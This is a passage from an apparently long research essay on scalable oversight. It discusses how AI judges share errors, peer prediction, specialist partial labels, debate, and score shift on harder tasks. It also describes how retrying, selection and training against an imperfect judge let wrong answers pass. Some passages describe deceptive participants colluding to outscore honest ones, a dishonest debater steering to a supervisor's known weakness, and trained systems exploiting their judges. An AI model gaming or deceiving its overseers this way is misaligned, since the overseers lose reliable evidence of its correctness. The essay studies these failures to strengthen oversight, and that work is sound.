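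Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several groups of judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The pairs came from RewardBench, a standard test for AI judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The other two follow from them if the judges within a group are equally accurate and equally correlated. Those two columns show what a developer without labels would conclude.

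| Judges and test | Actual accuracy | Error correlation | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 64% | 77% |
| Three Gemini models, RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 94% | 97% |
| Five small open models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 68% | 80% |
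| Three Gemini models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.32 | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 84% | 91% |

The open models on PKU-SafeRLHF come close to the invented example. They agree 68% of the time, which gives an inferred accuracy of 80%, but their actual accuracy is 65%. For the three strongest judges, actual accuracy is 21 points lower on PKU-SafeRLHF than on RewardBench, but inferred accuracy is only 6 points lower, so a developer who relied on agreement would miss most of the drop. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their open models, but a systematic bias in the labels could still distort that correlation.

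In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.39 on average. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges, the average error rate of these nine is only as precise as that of 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

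The nine model judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 70.7% of the answers, slightly fewer than the 72.0% recovered by majority vote. Many of the items divide human opinion, which explains some of the errors. But the correlation between the judges' errors was higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where the answers are more definite. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also raised the correlation, from 0.39 to 0.46.

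A panel can still be useful when its members share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations amount to about 2.6 independent votes but together outperform every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

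Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments on RewardBench, adding the five small open models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges alone did better, at 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a trusted sample of about 100 labelled cases to identify shared errors and choose a voting rule, but on hard tasks, agreement between judges was supposed to replace such labels.

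### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, a technique from economics, uses several systems' answers to reward honesty rather than measure accuracy. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.
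3. The second participant scores the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If its answer raised the probability from 20% to 40%, it scores log 2, or about 0.69.
4. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is the average of what it earned by helping the expert.

Suppose a participant's evidence implies an 80% chance that another participant will answer yes. If the first participant reports honestly, an expert with the same background beliefs also arrives at 80%. The expected logarithm of the probability the expert gives to the other participant's actual answer is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. If a misleading report moves the expert to 30%, the expected value falls to 0.8 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.7 = −1.03. Any figure other than 80% gives a lower expected value, so a participant gains nothing by lying as long as the others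 are honest.

Qiu and colleagues prove that universal honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, if everyone starts with the same beliefs. If beliefs differ but come from the same population, the result holds approximately for large groups of participants and experts. Other equilibria can give an equal reward, though. For example, if every participant swapped yes and no and the expert expected it, the participants' answers would predict each other just as well.

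In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why better-informed answers should win. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, the obvious answer is that it turns 3 times, but it actually turns 4 times. People who know why it is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but people who believe it is 3 have no reason to expect anyone to say 4. The same puzzle appeared in an American university entrance exam in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong. The theorem only gives participants a reason to report what they believe, so if every participant made that mistake, they would all honestly answer 3, and peer prediction could not correct them.

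To test peer prediction in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters, and worked better than using rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. In evaluation, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

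These are good results for supervising a more capable system, but they were uneven. The honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across topics within mathematics, but at −0.56 in general knowledge. When two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave them higher scores than the honest ones. A smaller expert did better. Qiu and colleagues suggest large, diverse groups as a defence against collusion, though their slides describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution. An honest majority is a strong assumption if developers train all the participants in similar ways.

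Peer prediction scores are also only relative. A developer can use them to rank answers or models, but would still need labels to set a threshold that keeps errors below a given limit.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, ask each supervisor only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random for each question. A yes gives the full answer, and a no rules out one option.

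The developer can calculate an AI system's accuracy A from the ruled-out options alone.

1. Let m be the share of these cases in which the AI system chose the option that the specialist ruled out.
2. If the AI system is right, its answer never matches the ruled-out option, because that option is wrong.
3. If it is wrong, it chose one of K − 1 wrong options. The developer picked the specialist at random, so each wrong option was equally likely to be the one ruled out, and the chance of a match is 1/(K − 1).
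4. So m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)m.

With four options and matches in 10% of cases, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options, m is the match rate, and q = 1 − m.

A ruled-out option gives less information than a full answer, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many cases for an equally precise estimate. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

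The same reasoning works for a supervisor that chooses among several options, and when the developer accepts only the verdicts that pass a threshold. The selective risk is then (K − 1)m, with m measured among the accepted cases. To show with 95% confidence that this risk is below 10% with four options, the developer has to show that m is below 3.3%. That takes 89 cases without a match, compared with 29 fully labelled cases without an error. Because the specialists' partial labels come from the target domain, the guarantee applies to that domain, and it doesn't require the supervisor's errors to be independent of anything.

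Yin and colleagues tested the estimator with GPT-5-nano. They estimated the model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 300 ruled-out options per run. The estimates averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its accuracy on the full set of answers. On a smaller set of difficult science questions, the estimates averaged 59.2% and the actual accuracy was 59.5%, but the estimate from a single run had a standard deviation of about 9 points. However, they created the specialists' replies from the known answers, so every reply was correct.

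Real specialists will make mistakes, and some of these would make the AI system look better than it is. Suppose that the system is right 70% of the time with four options, and that when it wrongly chooses a disease in the specialist's field, the specialist makes the same mistake half the time. Those cases then drop out of the ruled-out set, and the estimated accuracy rises to about 84%. The scheme therefore depends on specialists not sharing the AI system's errors. It also needs questions with a fixed list of answers that divide neatly between fields.

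### Splitting a hard task into familiar questions

A related proposal is to split each hard task into small questions of a kind for which the developer has already measured the supervisor's error rate using labels. That rate then applies to each small question, provided that the questions resemble the labelled ones and that somebody can tell whether the answers together settle the original task.

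But small error rates add up. If 50 answers must all be right and each independently fails 2% of the time, at least one will be wrong 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To reduce that to 10%, the developer would need each answer to fail at most 0.21% of the time. Demonstrating a rate that low with the binomial bound would take about 1,420 labelled cases without an error.

If the errors are not independent, the 2% figure alone means only that the whole task could fail anywhere from 2% to 100% of the time. It fails 2% of the time if all 50 answers are always wrong together, and 100% of the time if every task contains exactly one wrong answer.

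Taking the majority answer of three supervisors on each question would help a great deal if the supervisors erred independently. Each majority answer would be wrong 0.12% of the time, and the whole task would fail about 6% of the time. But if the supervisors' errors had a correlation of 0.56, as among the three strongest judges on RewardBench, each majority answer would be wrong at least 1.1% of the time. If errors on different questions were independent, the whole task would then fail at least 44% of the time.

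In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise the same problem for AI-generated safety research. They argue that existing methods of this kind may fail because they have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors. Fifty sound experiments can still mislead if the person combining them overlooks an assumption they share.

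Debate is one of those methods. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and in some versions they narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the supervisor then judges. The supervisor answers one question instead of 50, but its failure rate can still exceed 2% because the debaters choose the question. Suppose the supervisor always fails on one recognisable kind of question, which makes up 2% of the labelled cases, and is right on everything else. A task with 50 steps drawn from the same mix has a 64% chance of containing at least one question of that kind. A dishonest debater who knows the weakness can steer the argument to that step and win.

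Against such an opponent, the developer needs to know the error rate on the worst kind of question the opponent can find, not the average error rate. Labelled cases can put an upper bound on that rate only for the kinds of question the developer has thought to test separately.

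## Does a confidence score mean the same thing on harder tasks?

The four views first disagree about whether a given confidence score corresponds to the same accuracy on harder tasks. Developers who reweight labelled cases by score, or who apply a probe to a new domain, assume that it does. Those who rely on several supervisors also assume this, because they use the supervisors' agreement as their score. Learning theorists reply that unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption. But researchers can test it on harder tasks whose answers they know.

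### When right answers become rare

Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of right answers to mathematics problems and 5% of wrong ones. In the labelled domain, half the answers are right. Of 1,000 answers, the judge approves 450 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so 94.7% of its approvals are correct. In the target domain, only 2% of answers are right. Of 1,000 answers there, the judge approves 18 of the 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 26.9% of its approvals are correct.

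This is label shift, since only the share of right answers has changed. The judge's overall accuracy even rises, from 92.5% to 94.9%, because nearly all the answers are now wrong and the judge is good at rejecting wrong answers.

The judge approves right answers 18 times as often as wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 18. For at least 90% of approved answers to be right, those odds must be at least 9 to 1 after approval, and so at least 1 to 2 before it. Approvals therefore stay within a 10% error limit if and only if at least a third of all answers are right.

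Conditional shift makes the problem worse. If wrong answers to the harder problems are also more convincing, and the judge approves 20% of them, it approves 196 wrong answers along with the 18 right ones, so only 8.4% of its approvals are correct. A developer who used the acceptance rate to correct for label shift alone would estimate that 81% are correct.

If only 2% of 1,000 answers are right, the judge would have to approve just one of the 980 wrong answers, instead of 49, for an approval to keep its original meaning. It could do this if its confidence drops on problems it can't assess, so that it withholds approval from most answers to them. Its scores would have to fall as fast as accuracy does.

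Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found that the meaning of a confidence score can differ on harder tasks. Their company, FuturixAI, built a judge that reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the answer is right. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers that four older language models gave to mathematics problems, of which 36% were right, and then used it to train another model, Qwen3-1.7B. On the full set of training problems, most of which Qwen got right at least half the time, the judge's probabilities were on average 4 to 6 percentage points too low. On the 1,758 problems that Qwen mostly failed, the average probability was 28%, but only 17% of its answers were right. Errors in both directions are what label shift predicts when the share of right answers differs from the 36% in the calibration data.

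The judge still ranked the answers to the hard problems well, with an AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold of 50%, it passed 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so slightly under 60% of the answers it passed were right. If half of all the answers had been right, the same pass rates would have raised that share to about 87%.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor moved the judge to other subjects, answers that it scored above 90% before calibration were right 87% of the time in mathematics and 94% in a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 74% in programming. Label shift can't explain the lower figure for programming. Label shift alone would have made high scores more reliable there than in mathematics, because 60% of all the programs were right, compared with 36% of the mathematics answers. A wrong program can look exactly like a right one to a judge that reads code without running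 it, because, as Agnihotri and Kapoor point out, such a judge can't see the unusual input on which the program fails.

### Thresholds on harder questions

The most detailed study of thresholds and difficulty is by Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, mainly on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions with four options each. The confidence score was the probability a model gave to its chosen option. The models answered questions rather than judging another system's work, but an AI judge that picks from several options produces the same kind of score.

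In each of 500 trials, Salem and colleagues randomly split the questions in half. They used one half to find the loosest of 100 thresholds whose binomial bound on the error rate was at most 10%. They then checked whether more than 10% of the accepted answers in the other half were wrong, which was supposed to happen in at most 5% of trials.

Even without a shift, it happened in 9% to 11% of them. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but the binomial bound already allows for sample size. More likely causes are that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of attempts, and that the error rate in a test half can exceed 10% by chance when the true rate is lower.

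They then made the test harder. The calibration set was split evenly between easy, medium and hard questions, but the test set was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. The hard questions were the third with the lowest scores, using the tested model's own scores in one version and a different model's in the other. The table shows the share of trials that broke the limit.

| Model | No shift | Own scores define difficulty | Another model's scores define difficulty |
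|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The failures with self-defined difficulty were frequent but mostly small. A moderate change in the mix raised Qwen's average error rate to 9.9%, just within the limit. The other two models had lower average error rates.

These failures also don't show that the score's meaning changed. Drawing more questions from the hard third, which has the lowest scores, changes how often low scores occur but not how often answers with a given score are right. The threshold failed because more of the accepted answers had scores just above it. Without a shift, Qwen's threshold accepted 85% of questions and Llama's 70%, so both accepted some questions from the hard third. Gemma's accepted only 29%, which explains why adding hard questions affected it least. Weighting the labelled questions by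 score would correct for this kind of shift.

When another model defines difficulty, the hard questions include some that the tested model answers confidently and wrongly. Accuracy at a given confidence score can then fall, and Gemma's failure rate rose from 15% to 39%. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose tasks are hard by an outside standard, such as how few experts can do them. It is still an approximation, because the other model is also small and many of the same questions are probably hard for it too.

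The difference is clearer in a test where Salem and colleagues calibrated only on easy questions and tested only on hard ones. When they defined difficulty by the model's own scores, the threshold accepted none of the hard questions. This follows from the definition, since every hard question scored below every easy one. When another model defined difficulty instead, Qwen's threshold accepted some of the hard questions, and 23.3% of those answers were wrong, more than twice the limit.

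When fitted on hard questions and applied to easy ones, the method also accepted nothing if the model's own scores defined difficulty. This is probably because no threshold met the limit on the hard questions. Salem and colleagues explain that the threshold from the hard questions was too strict, but any threshold among those questions' scores would have accepted every easy question. A threshold fitted on the easy questions accepted all of them with 0.8% errors.

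### Separate thresholds and new labels

A developer with labelled cases at every level of difficulty can fit a separate threshold for each level. In the test with more hard questions, separate thresholds cut the share of failed trials to 0% for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma when the model's own scores determined difficulty. When another model's scores determined difficulty, the share fell to 2% for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma.

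Most of this protection comes from accepting fewer answers. Salem and colleagues' full method, which adds a correction for the number of thresholds and a fallback for small groups, accepted Qwen's answers to 48% of questions instead of 85%. When they tightened a single threshold until it accepted as many answers as the full method, it protected the worst-off difficulty group about as well in five of six comparisons. But they needed the full method's acceptance rate to know how strict to make the single threshold. Separate thresholds are a way to find a safe level of strictness, and they work only for labeled difficulty levels.

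A score's meaning can change even when the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using Qwen's ordinary prompt, then applied it when the model was asked to reason step by step. The share of answers that passed fell from 87% to 67%, and the error rate among them rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Refitting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but only 36% of answers then passed. Rewording the prompt in a more formal style made almost no difference. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) also found that the accuracy of AI proof verifiers depends on the prompt, for all six models they tested. If a developer gives the judge a new prompt for harder tasks, the score's meaning can therefore change because of the prompt as well as the difficulty.

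To find out how many new labels a developer needs, Salem and colleagues tested transfer to ARC from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with ten options each. For Llama, a threshold fitted on MMLU-Pro accepted 29% of ARC questions, and reweighting raised this to 38%. With only labelled ARC questions, the method accepted none with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. It therefore needed between 50 and 100 ARC labels to accept more questions than it did using all of MMLU-Pro. For Qwen and Gemma, the MMLU-Pro threshold accepted no ARC questions.

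This was a move to easier questions, where the main risk is accepting too few answers. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time, and no threshold met a 10% error limit. Salem and colleagues probably had the same problem when they moved between two sets of open-ended trivia questions, since the method accepted nothing even with 500 labels from the target set. They conclude that thresholds don't transfer between such sets, but transfer can't explain a failure with the target's own labels. The cause could be an inaccurate model or a weak confidence score.

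Labels for hard tasks are also likely to contain more mistakes. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of Qwen's calibration labels at random, the acceptance rate fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 9%. The limit held in every trial, because random mistakes make a mostly accurate model look worse than it is. Mistakes that the labellers share with the model would make it look better than it is.

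### Verifiers of mathematical proofs

Checking a proof is closer to the work that developers want supervisors to do. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps right or wrong. A solution counted as right only if every step was, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 were. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 AI verifiers. The first two columns below come from their results, and the other two follow from them.

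| Verifier | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Approvals that were correct | The same if half the solutions were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 78% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 9% | 69% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 54% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 39% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 80% | 25% | 55% |

GPT-5's pass rates are close to those of the hypothetical judge, and its approvals likewise become less reliable when correct solutions are rare. The weaker verifiers fail because they approve nearly everything, a problem that a test set with few wrong solutions would hide.

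Some verifiers that had done well on easier problems did badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The score combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions, and judging each correctly half the time would give about 50. Greater difficulty is only part of the reason for the drop, because Hard2Verify's solutions also came from stronger models and its markers rejected steps that lacked a proper justification. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is an older type of process reward model, which scores each step without writing out any reasoning. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the move to verifiers that reason before they judge.

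GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also each caught a larger share of the errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, than in solutions by the other two. This is the kind of conditional shift in which wrong answers become more convincing.

Results for models from 2026 are less uniform. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and counted a rejection as successful only if the model also gave sound reasons. They report separate results for 91 doctoral proofs.

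| Verifier | Valid proofs approved: all | Valid proofs approved: doctoral | Invalid proofs rejected: all | Invalid proofs rejected: doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 53% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 96% | 35% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 99% | 39% | 41% |

None of these four verifiers became worse at rejecting invalid proofs at doctoral level, but GPT-5.5 rejected valid ones much more often. On the full set, nearly all of its wrongful rejections were for trivial faults such as a conventional omission. So pass rates change with difficulty, but a developer can't assume that they change in the same direction for every verifier. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which another verifier had been unsure, which probably makes the two levels look more alike than they are. Also, 91 proofs is a small sample.

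They also trained an open model on about 2,000 expert annotations from the hard domain. Before training, it rejected 52% of invalid proofs in a held-out set. After training, and with eight separate checks of each proof, it rejected 85% and approved slightly more of the valid proofs than before.

The step from competition problems to research appears to be larger. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used GPT-5.4 mini as a verifier in both settings and let it check each text eight times. It found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify but only about 60% of 109 known errors in research papers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since papers are much longer and their authors had missed these errors before posting their work. On 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, the stronger GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 errors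 that expert referees had identified. Rewriting each proof as a series of self-contained pieces and checking them one by one raised this to 66%. A standard verifier did better in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), catching 8 of 10 invalid research proofs, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### What would show that a score keeps its meaning

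These studies of proofs mostly test yes-or-no verdicts, so they can't show whether a verdict given with 95% confidence is as reliable for a doctoral proof as for an undergraduate one. A direct test would fix the supervisor, its prompt and its score on easier tasks, then compare accuracy at the same score on harder tasks with known answers. An AUROC can't show whether accuracy at a given score stays the same, and an average calibration error can hide miscalibration among the highest scores, the ones a developer acts on.

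Researchers would have to measure difficulty by something other than the confidence score, such as the share of experts who can solve a task. Otherwise the test can succeed by definition, as it did when Salem and colleagues' threshold rejected every hard question. The researchers should also report what share of right verdicts and what share of wrong ones pass the threshold, so that readers can tell label shift from conditional shift.

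Such a test needs many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% at a given score, researchers need about 435 verdicts with that score at each level of difficulty. High scores should be rare on hard tasks if the supervisor is well calibrated, so researchers would need to label many more tasks in total. Agnihotri and Kapoor had only 49 graduate-level science answers with scores above 90%. About 76% of them were right, but the true figure could plausibly be from 61% to 87%.

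The probe that worked on MATH failed on AIME, so one successful step up in difficulty would be weak evidence about the next. Stable accuracy over several steps would be stronger evidence, especially if the researchers had predicted it. It would still help to know why the supervisor makes its mistakes. If Agnihotri and Kapoor's explanation for programs is right, high scores will be unreliable wherever a wrong answer differs from a right one only in something the judge can't observe. A developer can look for such tasks in the target domain without knowing their answers, and can let the judge run the code.

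## Does being supervised change the errors that the supervisor must catch?

So far, the harder tasks have come from outside, and the supervisor's verdicts have not affected what it judges next. But developers also use supervisors to choose between outputs and to train systems, and the verdicts then affect which outputs exist. The four views differ on this too. Reweighting requires a target distribution fixed in advance, and a developer who selects or trains on a judge's approvals violates that requirement even if the tasks stay the same.

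### Retrying until the judge approves

The judge from the previous section approves 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose it supervises a system that can solve half of its tasks, gets half of its attempts at those right, and never solves the rest. Of 1,000 first attempts, 250 are right and 750 are wrong. The judge approves 225 of the right ones and, on average, 37.5 of the wrong ones, so 85.7% of its approvals are correct.

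Now suppose the system retries each task until the judge approves an answer. On a solvable task, 45% of attempts are right and approved, and 2.5% are wrong and approved, so the approved answer is right 45/47.5 = 94.7% of the time. On an unsolvable task, the judge eventually approves a wrong answer, after 20 attempts on average. Every task now ends in an approval, and only 47.4% of the approvals are correct, even though the judge's error rates on each attempt haven't changed.

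*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a general formula for this. If an attempt at a given task has chance a of being both right and approved, and chance s of being approved, right or wrong, then the chance of ending with an approved right answer within N attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). Averaging this over the two kinds of task gives the following results.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right answer approved | Tasks with a wrong answer approved | Approvals that are correct |
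|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 3.8% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 11.7% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 47.3% | 22.7% | 67.6% |
| No limit | 47.4% | 52.6% | 47.4% |

The first few retries are worthwhile because they nearly double the number of right answers. After the tenth retry, almost every answer the judge accepts is wrong.

This is a label shift that supervision causes. The system makes about 2 attempts at each solvable task and 20 at each unsolvable one, so only 4.8% of the answers the judge reads are right, compared with 25% of first attempts. An approval still multiplies the odds of a right answer by 18, but the odds before approval are now 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 3.

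A developer can correct for this by recording the number of attempts. An answer is right 85.7% of the time if it was approved on the first attempt, 44.5% if on the fifth, and 4.1% if on the tenth. But those figures come from a labelled domain where half the tasks are solvable. If only a tenth of the harder tasks were solvable, 49% of first-attempt approvals would be correct, and 9.5% of approvals would be correct after unlimited retries.

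Real systems get stuck on some tasks, as the example assumes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, averaged a 27% success rate per attempt across 128 competition problems. If every problem were equally hard for it, the model would solve 96% of them when given ten attempts at each. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems. Newer models would solve many of those 44, but they would get stuck on the developer's hardest tasks instead.

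Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already pointed out that retrying cannot lower a verifier's chance of approving a wrong answer, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power the developer uses. They found that when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, used a related model's record on the same tasks to retry only the solvable ones, which raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain almost disappeared when the verifier approved 5% of wrong answers, the same rate as in the example. Most of the reward models (models trained to score answers) that Bae tested barely separated right answers from wrong ones on hard problems.

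### Choosing the answer with the highest score

A developer can have the system write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first approval. A score that is calibrated separately for every task stays calibrated under this selection, provided the answers are independent draws. If nine in ten of the answers that score 0.9 on a task are right, the same is true of those that are the best in their batch. A score that is calibrated only on average across tasks may not stay calibrated. Before selection, most of the high scores may come from easy tasks, but afterwards every task contributes its highest-scoring answer, including the tasks the system cannot solve.

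Selecting the highest-scoring answer also favours extreme scores, which are rare in the calibration set. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, accuracy approaches the accuracy of answers at the very top of the score range, and this can differ greatly between subjects. Picking the best of 4 to 64 answers with a score that combined many judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on competition mathematics, but only about 43% on graduate-level science questions. Selecting with a single judge call per answer gave 46% to 49% on the science questions.

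*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of how optimising against an imperfect reward model affects the true score. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, the true score first rose and then fell. When they selected the best of n answers, the true score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). The peak was higher when the smaller reward models had more parameters or more training data.

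Gao and colleagues explain part of this by supposing that the score is the truth plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in the score is noise. We can correct for this by shrinking the scores, using a calibration set drawn before selection. But these assumptions can't explain why the true score fell. At high levels of optimisation, the reward model must have been making another kind of error, on outputs that an ordinary calibration set would rarely contain.

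Adding labels brings only slow improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true scores. It proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, optimising harder cannot increase the achievable gain, and going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about a quarter.

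They tested the dependence on M by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, using up to 300,000 comparisons and selecting from up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, a plain log M did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

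### Training on the judge's approvals

Training goes further than selection because it changes which answers the system writes. Each time the judge accepts a wrong answer, the system receives a reward, and similar answers become more common. Wrong answers that the judge catches gradually disappear. On tasks the system cannot solve, it can earn rewards only through wrong answers that the judge accepts.

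Suppose the judge approves 5% of wrong answers because it approves every wrong answer of one kind, which makes up 5% of the total, and rejects all the others. Training the supervised model could make that kind so common that nearly all wrong answers pass. The judge would still give the same verdict on the same text, but its approvals would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

In principle, this is a covariate shift with overlap, so reweighting can handle it. But the developer has to describe the answers finely enough to tell the two kinds apart, and re-estimate the weights as training proceeds. Training can also produce kinds of wrong answer that the labelled domain doesn't contain. The adversary in the impossibility theorems, who chooses the answers after seeing the algorithm, is then a better model than an accidental shift.

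Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured how a checker's error rate changes during training. They trained two small open models to add and subtract decimals, a task on which they could check every answer, and planted different errors in the checker. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed the training but hardly affected the final accuracy. When the checker consistently approved answers that were close but wrong, accuracy levelled off well below the level reached with a perfect checker, and by about step 50 of 500 the checker was approving nearly every wrong answer. Some other consistent errors drove accuracy almost to zero.

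The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker approve near misses on only one side of the right answer, it approved fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the trained models ended up less accurate. Using a perfect checker for one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but not the ones that had collapsed. Even then, the faulty checker usually ended up approving nearly 100% of wrong answers. A developer could therefore end up with a more accurate model but a checker whose approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

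This evidence comes from small models, a simple task and deliberately planted errors, but real checkers' errors do cluster. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes an automatic answer checker that approved 16% of a set of slightly wrong numbers. That average combined one range in which it approved none with another in which it approved all. Learned judges may be easier to exploit than fixed rules. Egashira and colleagues cite an experiment on mathematics problems by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which judges based on language models were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers. Training with those judges nevertheless produced worse systems, because the systems learned to exploit the judges.

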